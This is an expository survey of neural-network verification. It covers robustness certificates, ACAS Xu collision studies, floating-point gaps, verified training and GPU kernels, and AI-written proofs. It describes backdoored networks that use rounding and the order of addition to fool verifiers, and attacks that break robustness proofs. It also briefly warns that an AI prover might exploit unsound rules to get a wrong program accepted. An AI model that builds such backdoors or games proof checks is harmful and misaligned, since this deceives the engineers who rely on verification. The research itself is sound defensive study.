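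Tristan and colleagues used the same tools to prove that a program can learn decision stumps, and the two theorems are independent. If some threshold on an income score perfectly separated the applicants who would repay from those who would not, a stump that learned it would approve 50% of one group and 80% of the other, which breaks the four-fifths rule. More accurate learning would make this violation more certain.

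### When robustness certifies a mistake

A proof of local robustness is desirable only if the right answer stays the same within the chosen distance. Suppose the right answer is "positive" for numbers above 0 and "negative" for the rest, and a verifier proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every number within 0.4 of 0.3. That range runs from −0.1 to 0.7, and the right answer changes at 0, so the proof guarantees that the classifier is wrong about some numbers in the range.

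Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with images. They studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This means that for 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed the recorded answer after any such change. They then looked for changes within this limit that turn one digit into another.

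Their program took an image, searched for the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed pixels to make the first image more like the second. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images altered by the program and for 88% of those altered by hand.

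| Images | Classifier agrees with the original label | Classifier agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 96% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | not reported | 12% |

The certificate was mathematically correct, but it was based on the original label being the right answer, even for images that people now read as a different digit. The hand-made images are deliberately extreme, so 12% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. They do show that accuracy under attack can fall below 87%, which a reader would naturally take the certificate to rule out.

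Training for robustness also seemed to make this failure more common. With changes limited to 0.3, people read 21 of 100 altered images as a different digit. An ordinary classifier agreed with them on 33% of those images, and one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. This comparison covers only 21 images, but models trained with increasing limits showed the same trend.

Choosing a smaller distance reduces the problem. A limit of 0.4 is unusually large, and verifiers often use 8/255, or about 0.03, on colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point to research in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people looking at small photographs, so some proposed limits for such images may be too large. But no single distance is right for every change. Replacing a bird with a pineapple can alter an image by the same total amount as adding faint noise that nobody notices. Tramèr and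 colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

Later work on global robustness has to deal with a stricter version of this conflict. If a classifier had to give the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs, small steps could connect any two inputs in a continuous range, so it would have to give one answer everywhere. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid this by limiting how far a numerical output may move:

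|N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

This property suits a cruise-control system, whose acceleration should change gradually when the traffic does. But someone still has to choose δ, and a controller that changes its output gradually may brake too gently in an emergency.

### Good advice and a collision

Each ACAS Xu property is about a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on what the aircraft does over a minute or more.

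One of the ten properties requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. If each aircraft is flying at 1,000 feet per second, they will meet in at most 0.9 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, which is too little to avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 500 feet. A network can therefore satisfy the property even when its advice comes too late.

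Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that its sensors were perfect, its aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million cases and worked backwards, calculating where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision, and repeated the process until they reached the start of an encounter, when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart.

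To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded each aircraft's position, speed and heading before passing them to the networks. Because rounding could create false alarms, they replayed the suspicious encounters with the original, unrounded system. That system also had collisions, and the search usually found one in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but numerically far apart, so an ordinary robustness property would never compare them.

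These networks also violated some of the ten properties, so the collisions don't prove that a system satisfying all ten would be unsafe. But Bak and Tran explain that no set of facts about single decisions can establish safety without accounting for how the aircraft moves between decisions.

They did prove that the rounded system never has a collision under narrower conditions, when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

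Whether the system passes also depends on whether the specification allows any failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. The system would easily meet a specification that allowed one collision in 10,000 such encounters. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, favour specifications of this kind, because people train networks on random data and may reasonably accept failures on very unlikely inputs. But it is hard to know which inputs are unlikely. The simulations treated every combination of speeds and angles as equally common, whereas some are more common than others in real traffic, and an attacker could choose a dangerous one.

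### Deriving the network's property from the system's

Bak and Tran's result suggests starting with the whole flight and working out what it requires of the network. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, recommends this order and gives an example from automatic emergency braking, in which a network misclassified several road images. One mistake did not affect the vehicle's safety and another was a real hazard, but a specification for the network alone would count both as errors.

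Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a method. It begins with a control envelope, a set of rules that permits several actions in each situation. Someone first proves that a system that always follows the rules stays safe indefinitely. The method then derives the property that the network chooses a permitted action in every situation the proof covers. If a verifier proves this, the safety proof applies to the system with the network in control.

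Cruise control shows how a requirement on the road becomes a requirement on the network. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller makes a decision once a second. If it accelerates at a for the next second, it uses up 10 + a/2 metres and is then closing at 10 + a metres per second. Braking from that speed takes (10 + a)²/10 metres. To avoid a collision, the car therefore needs

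10 + a/2 + (10 + a)²/10 < 30,

which means that a must be below about 3.5. This is a condition on a single output of the network. If the network meets the corresponding condition in every situation from which braking can still prevent a collision, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip. The conclusion assumes that the brakes work and that the car in front keeps a constant speed.

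Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise pilots to climb or descend. The networks' advice depends partly on their previous advice, so the team checked eight cases, all with the other aircraft in level flight. They proved the networks safe in two cases, where the previous advice was not to climb or not to descend. The other six were unsafe. In one example, a network that had advised a climb then advised a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The tool also mapped all the unsafe regions, so engineers could retrain the networks or switch to a backup controller there.

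The proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and further tests found failures even in the two safe cases when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The largest network the researchers verified had 270 neurons. The method also needs inputs with a physical meaning. Seshia and colleagues reported in 2018 that, for a network that reads camera images, they could use a system's requirement to decide where to search for dangerous mistakes but could not turn it into a specification for the network.

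### Why some properties get most of the attention

Local robustness dominates the field even though it is rarely what users ultimately want. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that this property can be stated for any classifier, including one that reads images or text, where a fuller specification is impractical. A researcher needs only a model, some labelled examples and a distance, and doesn't have to consult a domain expert such as a pilot or a doctor.

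The tools reinforce this choice. Most verifiers accept properties written in a format called VNN-LIB, which was designed mainly for local robustness and describes the inputs and outputs of one network with simple linear conditions. According to Alberti and colleagues, it can't express hyperproperties or properties that involve several networks. For example, an engineer who has compressed a network can't use it to check directly whether the small version always gives nearly the same output as the original. CAISAR, the platform they built, works with nine existing verifiers. It lets users write such a property and translates it into a form that existing verifiers can check, so the limitation is partly in the format rather than the methods.

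Benchmarks encourage researchers to keep proving the same properties, such as the ten for ACAS Xu. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) explains that the organisers chose the time limit so that all the ACAS Xu questions would fit into six hours. Fixed questions make tools easy to compare and have helped make verifiers much faster. But competitions score tools by how many questions they answer, regardless of what the answers mean for safety.

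For example, one of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" not be the network's least preferred advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, which would account for most of the 47 counterexamples in the 2026 competition. A violation would probably cause an unnecessary turn, not a collision. The paper also estimates how often violations occur, and finds that at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs violate the property in one network. A single counterexample doesn't show whether a network fails this often or only at a few isolated points.

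In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for concentrating on small models and neglecting training data and complete systems. They want regulators to require guarantees before companies sell learning systems, as standards already do for other safety-critical software. Such rules could change which properties people prove, because companies would need evidence for the properties regulators require instead of those that are easiest to prove with the tools.

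Aviation shows how this might work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for evidence that a model behaves correctly and stably in all the conditions it is meant for. Engineers already have a detailed specification for collision-avoidance networks, because these networks are compressed versions of a large table of advice. One version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but the latest flight computers described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) have 512 megabytes of memory.

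Christensen and colleagues therefore chose exact agreement with the table as their property. They trained networks that reproduce at least 97% of the entries in simplified versions of the system, and stored the remaining entries in a small backup table. The program looks in the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. They checked every entry, so the combined system gives the original table's advice at every point that table lists.

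This is a much stronger property than ten selected requirements, and it doesn't depend on how well training went, because a worse network only needs a larger backup table. But checking every listed point doesn't cover the situations between them, which an earlier version of the method did cover for a reduced problem. A perfect copy of the table also includes its mistakes, and Teuber and colleagues cite earlier research that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

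How someone will use a theorem can matter as much as tools and rules in choosing which property to prove. Teuber and colleagues' property was hard for existing verifiers because it involved curves instead of straight-line conditions. They had to build a new tool to check it, and did so because their safety proof needed exactly that property. A researcher comparing verifiers has no such reason to prefer it to local robustness.

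### Do partial properties add up?

Sceptics can argue that the open-ended list of properties is a weakness. People can agree on a one-line definition of correctness for a file-compression program, but for learning systems they have proposed ten kinds of property without agreeing on which are enough, and some of them conflict. A company could prove the easiest ones and advertise the result as "verified", even though a system can satisfy many properties and still be useless, as the loan model that refuses everyone does.

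Supporters reply that engineers rarely have a complete specification for conventional software either. Aircraft makers prove that flight software has no invalid memory accesses without also proving that it flies the aircraft well. Selsam and colleagues say that developers can adopt their approach gradually, using specifications that cover only part of what a program should do. Mangal and colleagues consider partial properties the only option for neural networks.

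A list of proved properties establishes that a flight is safe only if someone has also shown that those properties together imply safety. Without that step, each proof still rules something out, and two proofs about the same model rule out more than one does. Teuber and colleagues showed that their property implies safety, so it gives a guarantee about the aircraft, within the limits of their model. Nobody did this for the ten ACAS Xu properties, and nobody knows how to do it for local robustness on photographs, because that would require a specification of what the photographs show.

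Partial properties could still be worth proving without that step if models that have them fail less often in practice. Researchers could test this with ACAS Xu by training a few hundred sets of networks that differ only in their random seeds, checking the ten properties on each, and counting the collisions in simulated encounters based on recorded air traffic. They should compare sets that reproduce the original table equally well, because a more accurate set might both satisfy more properties and cause fewer collisions. If the sets with more proved properties had fewer collisions, the properties would be useful evidence of safety even though they don't imply it.

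A hospital or factory could run several image classifiers on the same incoming images for a year and record their mistakes. Researchers would then check whether the number of local-robustness proofs for each model predicted its mistakes better than its accuracy on ordinary test images did. If it didn't, local robustness would still matter where attackers can alter the images, but it would be a poor reason to trust a model elsewhere.

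## Does the proof apply to the program that runs?

A proof helps a hospital or an airline only if the property holds for the program they run. Most proofs about machine learning concern functions on real numbers, which computers usually have to round. Developers and their tools turn such a function into a running program in several steps, and each step can change the function's output.

The trouble begins with addition. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so near 100 million the available numbers are 8 apart, and 100 million plus 1 rounds back to 100 million. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

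(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both results are 1. A theorem that assumes the order of a sum doesn't matter is therefore true for real numbers but can be false for the program that runs. Developers can't always keep the order the same, because graphics processors split long sums among many threads, and the order may depend on the chip, the library and the number of inputs the program handles at once.

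### From the theorem to the chip

Rounding is only one of the steps. In the table, a GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run together. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers become floating-point numbers | The computer rounds each result | Sums depend on their order, and very large results become infinite |
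| The model becomes an exported graph | A tool records the model's operations | The recording can leave out a branch of the program |
| A compiler rewrites the graph | It merges and reorders operations | The faster version can compute something else |
| GPU kernels carry out the operations | Many threads share the work | One thread can read a number before another has written it |
| The chip runs the kernels | Circuits do the arithmetic | A defective chip or driver can return wrong numbers |

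George and colleagues point out that a tool may export a model by running it once and recording the operations it performs. Suppose a model returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the tool runs it on x = 2. The exported graph may return x for every input. A verifier could then prove that the graph's output always increases with its input, although the original model returns 0 for every negative input.

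Selsam and colleagues were open about the limits of Certigrad's proof. They assumed the usual properties of real numbers and integrals without constructing either. They acknowledge that running the program with floating-point numbers "technically invalidates the specification". The theorem also applies to the running program only if Eigen's matrix operations, which Certigrad calls through a small amount of unverified C++, match the versions in the proof.

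A developer who wants correct gradients can reasonably ignore rounding, since small rounding errors rarely affect the result much. Ignoring it is less safe when someone is trying to exploit those errors.

### Breaking robustness proofs with rounding errors

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) started with 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved local robustness. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they altered pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the running network changed its answer.

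PyTorch can compute a convolution in several ways, and Jia and Rinard attacked five of them. In 82 of 320 cases they found an image that contradicted the proof. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable, with contradictions for 7 of the 32 digits and 25 of the 32 photographs.

These images were placed at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often proofs fail by accident. In the hardest case that succeeded, the right answer led by only 0.00032 when the random search began. A developer might therefore verify a slightly larger distance than necessary and treat the difference as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, especially if the attacker also supplies the network. A layer that multiplies its inputs by ten million can make a negligible rounding error large enough to change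 the network's answer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. One of these neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The network misclassifies almost every input in the environment the attacker has chosen and behaves normally elsewhere.

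Another version responds to the order of addition. Its accuracy depended on the software library, the processor and the number of images it classified together:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

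Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them detected the backdoor in the table, but all missed the one that detects precision and a harder one based on the order of operations. The harder one adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴, then subtracts 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, a program that follows this order gets exactly 512, but one that starts with 2²⁴ loses every 1 to rounding and gets 0.

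Many verifiers already allow for rounding by widening their intervals whenever a result is inexact. That doesn't help here because every step is exact in left-to-right order, so the interval is just [512, 512], which excludes 0. None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried used an order that triggered this backdoor, but another environment might.

A standard bound from numerical analysis would catch it. If u is the largest relative rounding error, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, then adding n numbers in any order produces an error of at most

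(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

provided that nothing becomes too large to store. Here n is 514 and the bound is about 1,026, so a verifier that used it would have to allow for every result from −514 to 1,538. That range includes 0, and the proof would fail, as it should. For an ordinary neuron with 784 inputs, whose terms have absolute values adding up to 100, the allowance is only about 0.005.

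The allowance grows from layer to layer, so it would make some true properties impossible to prove. It also doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which add up different numbers. Szász and colleagues think finding the exact range over all orders of operations is probably NP-hard. They expect useful verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order.

Developers can also avoid floating point. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the numbers overflow, so a network that stores its weights and intermediate results as integers can match its mathematical description exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, although there is much less research on training and verifying them than on floating-point networks.

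### Privacy and the gaps in random noise

Rounding can defeat a proof of privacy too. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. If databases D and D′ differ in one person's record, a program M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

for every set S of possible results, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A common method adds random noise from a bell-like distribution, the Laplace distribution, to a count. On paper, the noise can turn any count into any real number.

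Ilya Mironov showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012) that the usual floating-point sampler leaves gaps between the numbers it can produce. If the noise is always a multiple of 0.3, for example, and the true count is either 0 or 1, a published result of 0.7 can come only from a count of 1, so it reveals the count. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 0, and no value of ε can make it true. Mironov found that all four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable to an attack based on such gaps.

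*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros et al., 2025) describes SampCert, a Lean library that removes the gaps. It generates whole-number noise from random bits using integer arithmetic. With this noise added, a count of 0 and a count of 1 can each produce any whole number, and formal proofs show that each result has exactly the right probability. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its privacy products. The proofs still assume that the bits are random, but Certigrad makes the larger assumption that its entire Gaussian sampler is correct.

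### Where verified systems have failed

SampCert replaced an idealised sampler with one that can run exactly as proved. Most verified programs still depend on unverified code around them. To examine this code, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems in which several servers work together (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

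Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the teams had proved correct.

This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, and also that a verified system as a whole can still be unreliable. It also suggests that testing is most useful at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests this boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. None of the three systems was for machine learning, but a training program has even more such boundaries, because it depends on compilers, GPU kernels and communication libraries that change every few months.

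### One graph for running and proving

George and colleagues built TorchLean to remove some of these boundaries. A developer describes a network once, in Lean, and TorchLean turns the description into a graph of named operations. TorchLean uses this graph to run the network, compute gradients and prove bounds on the outputs, so it needs no export tool between these steps. Lean can interpret the same graph over real numbers, rounded numbers or intervals.

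Their theorem about backpropagation fits on one line. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the graph's outputs with respect to its inputs at a point x, and let s be a list that gives each output a weight. The theorem is

backprop(G, x, s) = Dᵀs.

The theorem rules out, for example, a mistake that can occur when a value is used twice. If a graph computes 3x and x² and adds them, backpropagation has to add the derivatives 3 and 2x. A program that overwrites the first with the second returns 2 at x = 1 instead of 5. The theorem needs extra conditions at corners such as the one in ReLU. Like Certigrad's theorem, it is about real numbers, but it doesn't cover random draws, which Certigrad's does.

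For proofs about trained models, TorchLean can use results from faster tools. An outside verifier finds bounds for every layer, and a checker in Lean recalculates the steps and accepts only the bounds it can confirm. This resembles the hybrid perceptron, whose checker rejected bad separators from an unverified program. On 30 questions about handwritten digits, the methods inside Lean proved at most 6 properties, while an outside tool on a graphics processor produced bounds good enough for 13. George and colleagues count such bounds as proved only after the Lean checker has recalculated them.

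Even then, we have to place some trust in the computer's arithmetic. The checks on the handwritten digits used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel can't check. TorchLean also includes an exact, bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, with a proof that its basic operations round correctly as long as the results stay finite. But computing with this definition is very slow. One step in verifying a controller took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python.

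To train models at a practical speed, TorchLean calls GPU kernels written outside Lean, including those for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention. George and colleagues haven't verified these kernels. They explicitly assume that each kernel approximately matches the corresponding operation in the graph.

### Proving that a distributed program matches its reference

Other researchers start with the software that companies already use and prove that a complicated version of a model matches a simple one. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this for training runs that spread one model over thousands of GPUs. It proves that, for every input, one complete training step of the distributed version, including the gradients, gives the same results as it would on one imaginary GPU of unlimited size.

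Imagine that two GPUs share the calculation of x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Each computes one product, and then they exchange and add the results. If a bug leaves out the exchange, the first GPU carries on with x₁w₁ alone. TrainVerify treats the numbers as symbols and asks an automatic solver whether

x₁w₁ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

for all values. The solver finds a counterexample such as x₂ = w₂ = 1.

Real models add up thousands of products at a time, far too many for the solver. Lu and colleagues divide the calculation into stages, shrink the lists of numbers within each stage, and prove on paper that agreement at the small size implies agreement at full size. They can shrink a sum of thousands of products to a sum of two, but no further, because a single product would leave no addition to check.

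TrainVerify took 8.0 hours to verify a training plan for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, and 9.0 hours for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. DeepSeek-V3 is almost 5,000 times as large as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verifier competition. TrainVerify can handle models this large because its task is easier. It has to show that two calculations match, which it can do piece by piece, without working out how the model behaves on any region of inputs.

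Lu and colleagues reproduced 14 known bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found three new kinds of error in nnScaler, the framework they built it on. In one, the software split a long text among several GPUs without splitting the list of word positions to match, so the model treated every piece as the start of a text. The other two had not yet changed any results.

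Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present a faster tool, Scalify, in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*. Scalify applies rules that preserve a graph's meaning, such as replacing a multiplication split into parts with a single one, until the distributed graph matches the reference. It checked Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for a model of this size, whereas Lu and colleagues report 8 hours. The tasks also differ, since Scalify checked only inference on 32 processor cores, while TrainVerify checked a training step for 8,192 GPUs.

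A company may also run a model in a different framework from the one its designers used. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares models in the popular Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, which is designed for speed. The two versions often use different operations, so the paper's tool, Emerge, runs both, finds places where the numbers match, and proposes a general rule that would explain each match. A solver proves the rule where possible, but for operations whose inner workings it can't analyse, Emerge only tests the rule on random inputs. Its verdict that two versions are equivalent can therefore rest partly on tests.

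| Tool | What it compares with the reference | Known errors caught | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | A distributed training step | 14 of 14 | 3 kinds |
| Scalify | A distributed model producing answers | 17 of 19 | 5 |
| Emerge | The same model in another framework | 10 of 13 | 8 |

The researchers chose these known errors themselves, so the counts don't show what share of all errors the tools would find. The two that Scalify missed occurred outside the graph it examines. Zulkifli and colleagues write that if a verified model performs badly, software bugs can't be the cause. Their own list of limitations contradicts this, because Scalify doesn't cover errors in scheduling or in the software that runs the graph.

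TrainVerify also leaves out rounding, GPU kernels and communication libraries. Its proof uses real numbers, where even the smallest update changes a weight, so it would miss an error in which a 16-bit format rounds small updates away.

### Proofs about GPU kernels

The kernels that TorchLean and TrainVerify leave out are becoming harder to trust, because companies now have AI systems write them. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that checks whether an optimised kernel is equivalent to a simple one. Alex Aiken, a co-author, proposed verifying AI software in 2015. Volta analyses the lowest level of code that NVIDIA documents, so it also covers mistakes a compiler makes in producing that code.

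Volta runs every thread on symbols instead of numbers. If one thread might read a value before another has written it, Volta reports an error. If no such conflict exists, a theorem guarantees that the threads would produce the same formula in any order, so Volta needs to try only one. It then checks whether the formulas from the two kernels are equal. Volta took less than three minutes on each kernel tested, including ones for matrix multiplication and attention.

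One of their examples is softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores, the simple kernel computes the first probability as

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂),

while the optimised one first subtracts the larger score M from both:

e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^M gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent over the real numbers but not in 32-bit arithmetic. If x₁ is 100, then e^x₁ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large to store. The simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value instead of a probability, while the optimised one works. A developer who replaced the optimised kernel with the simple one could still obtain a proof, over the real numbers, that they agree.

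Volta also requires the sizes of all lists to be fixed in advance. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), which presents a competing tool, says Volta can't handle fusion, the merging of several operations into one kernel, and needs a reference written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language. Two other projects, ProofWright and Kuiper, use proof assistants but have so far covered only kernels from the first level of a standard set of tasks.

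### When the reference is wrong

A proof of equivalence carries over any error in the reference. If the reference contains the −μ² from the earlier sign error, a distributed program that repeats the mistake on 8,192 GPUs will pass, and one with the correct sign will fail.

Lu and colleagues get their single-GPU reference from nnScaler, the framework that also produces the distributed version. If nnScaler misread the model's code, both versions could be wrong in the same way. They also rewrote 40 operations by hand for the solver, including the rules for gradients, and a wrong rule could affect both sides of the comparison. The risk may grow as AI systems write more of the references. AI systems already partly wrote the references for *Racer* (2026), another tool for finding bugs in GPU kernels.

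A distributed program sometimes differs from its reference on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. To reduce communication between machines, a distributed run may choose only among parts on some of them. TrainVerify lets users replace such an approximation with the exact calculation before it compares the two versions. If they do, the proof applies to a slightly different program from the one that runs.

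A theorem like TorchLean's connects the gradients of a simple program to their mathematical definition. TrainVerify could then connect the simple program to the distributed one, and Volta could connect each operation to its kernel. Joining the proofs would require all three tools to define the operations in the same way, and rounding would still need a separate argument.

### Measuring the remaining gap

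Researchers could use existing data to measure how much rounding matters for robustness proofs. If rounding changes each class's score by at most E, the network's answer stays the same as long as the proof guarantees that the top class leads by more than 2E. The organisers of the verifier competition could calculate E for every network with a proof of local robustness and count how many of the proofs guarantee a lead that large. If nearly all do, rounding is a minor problem for networks from honest developers. Networks from strangers need a stricter test, in which attackers who know the hardware try to build a network that passes the verifier but violates the proved property when it runs.

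The study by Fonseca and colleagues is a good model for studying machine-learning code. Several companies could verify their training programs with tools like TrainVerify and Volta, keep running their usual tests, and record every error found over the next two years. For each error, they would note whether it was in the verified part, the reference, or the software underneath, and retrain a small model with and without it to measure the damage. The remaining gap would be small enough for ordinary use if these errors changed the results no more than a new random seed does. If some did much more harm, their locations would show which part of the trusted base to verify next.

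## What proofs cost now that AI can write them

Where to direct proof effort is a pressing question only if that effort is scarce, and for decades it was. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had spent about 20 person-years on the proof when it announced the result in 2009. The program has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 per line of C. Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and that large ones often take experts years. A team that verified the wrong program could therefore lose years of work.

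### How much of Certigrad's proof was necessary

Selsam and colleagues report that proving Certigrad correct substantially increased their workload but made the work less mentally demanding. They could think about one part of the system at a time, rather than how all the parts fit together as programmers normally must, because Lean checked that the properties of the parts implied the theorem about the whole. Some of the extra work was building their own libraries for gradients and probability. Mathlib now covers much of that mathematics.

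In hindsight, they had already removed every bug by the time they finished the main proof. They were still using their early, unsound rules of calculus at that point and had yet to prove most of the lemmas the proof relied on.

A partial proof may therefore find most of the bugs with a fraction of the work. Selsam and colleagues suggest that developers could write partial specifications, leave some theorems unproved, keep the simplified rules of calculus, or assume that an existing library is correct.

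One project can't show how often this works, and the researchers knew that no bugs remained only because they completed the proof. A partial proof can also approve a wrong program. Their early rules allowed a gradient to move inside an average without any conditions, which can give a wrong answer even when the cost has no jumps. Suppose x comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the cost is

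θ³ e^((1 − θ²)x).

The average cost is θ, so the true gradient is 1. But at θ = 0 the cost of each draw has a derivative of 0, so a program that averages these derivatives returns 0. Under the early rules, a developer could have proved that program correct.

Selsam and colleagues thought an honest developer was extremely unlikely to exploit such a gap by accident. That assumption is reasonable for people, whose proofs usually follow their understanding of the program, but less so for an AI system that tries many approaches and stops at the first proof Lean accepts. There is also less reason to take the risk as AI reduces the work of finishing a proof.

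### AI systems that verify programs

By October 2026, AI systems could prove almost everything in several benchmarks of program verification. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. One AI agent divides a theorem into lemmas and gives them to other agents, which can delegate in turn. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

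EasyProver resolves a task by proving either the statement or its negation. It resolved 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a collection of proof obligations from real verification projects. The study that introduced NTP4VC earlier in 2026 reported at most 3% for specialised provers. EasyProver also resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small programs on which the best result was 4.9% when it appeared in 2025.

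Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test, AEGIS. An AI agent writes solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, a tool translates them into Lean, and another agent writes statements about the translated programs. Proofs have to deal with details of real computers, for example by showing that a sum never exceeds the largest number that fits in 32 bits. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of the explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. Some of the unresolved statements may be false.

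Verifying a whole repository is harder than proving separate statements. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 repositories, ranging from smart contracts to numerical utilities, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The remaining specifications often depended on a few shared facts that the agent never found. Stronger models have appeared since.

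| Benchmark | Task | Best result in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or refute 189 statements about small programs | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Prove or refute 600 obligations from real projects | 99.5% |
| AEGIS | Prove 2,000 statements about programs translated from Rust | 52.7% |
| Vero | Write and verify 43 repositories | 27 completed |

Proofs are still long when AI writes them. In Vero, the best agent's median repository had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, a ratio of about 17 to 1, which is closer to seL4's than to Tan's typical range. But each line now costs less, and the cost is still falling. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports a system that raised the success rate from 47% to 60% while cutting the cost of running the model by about half.

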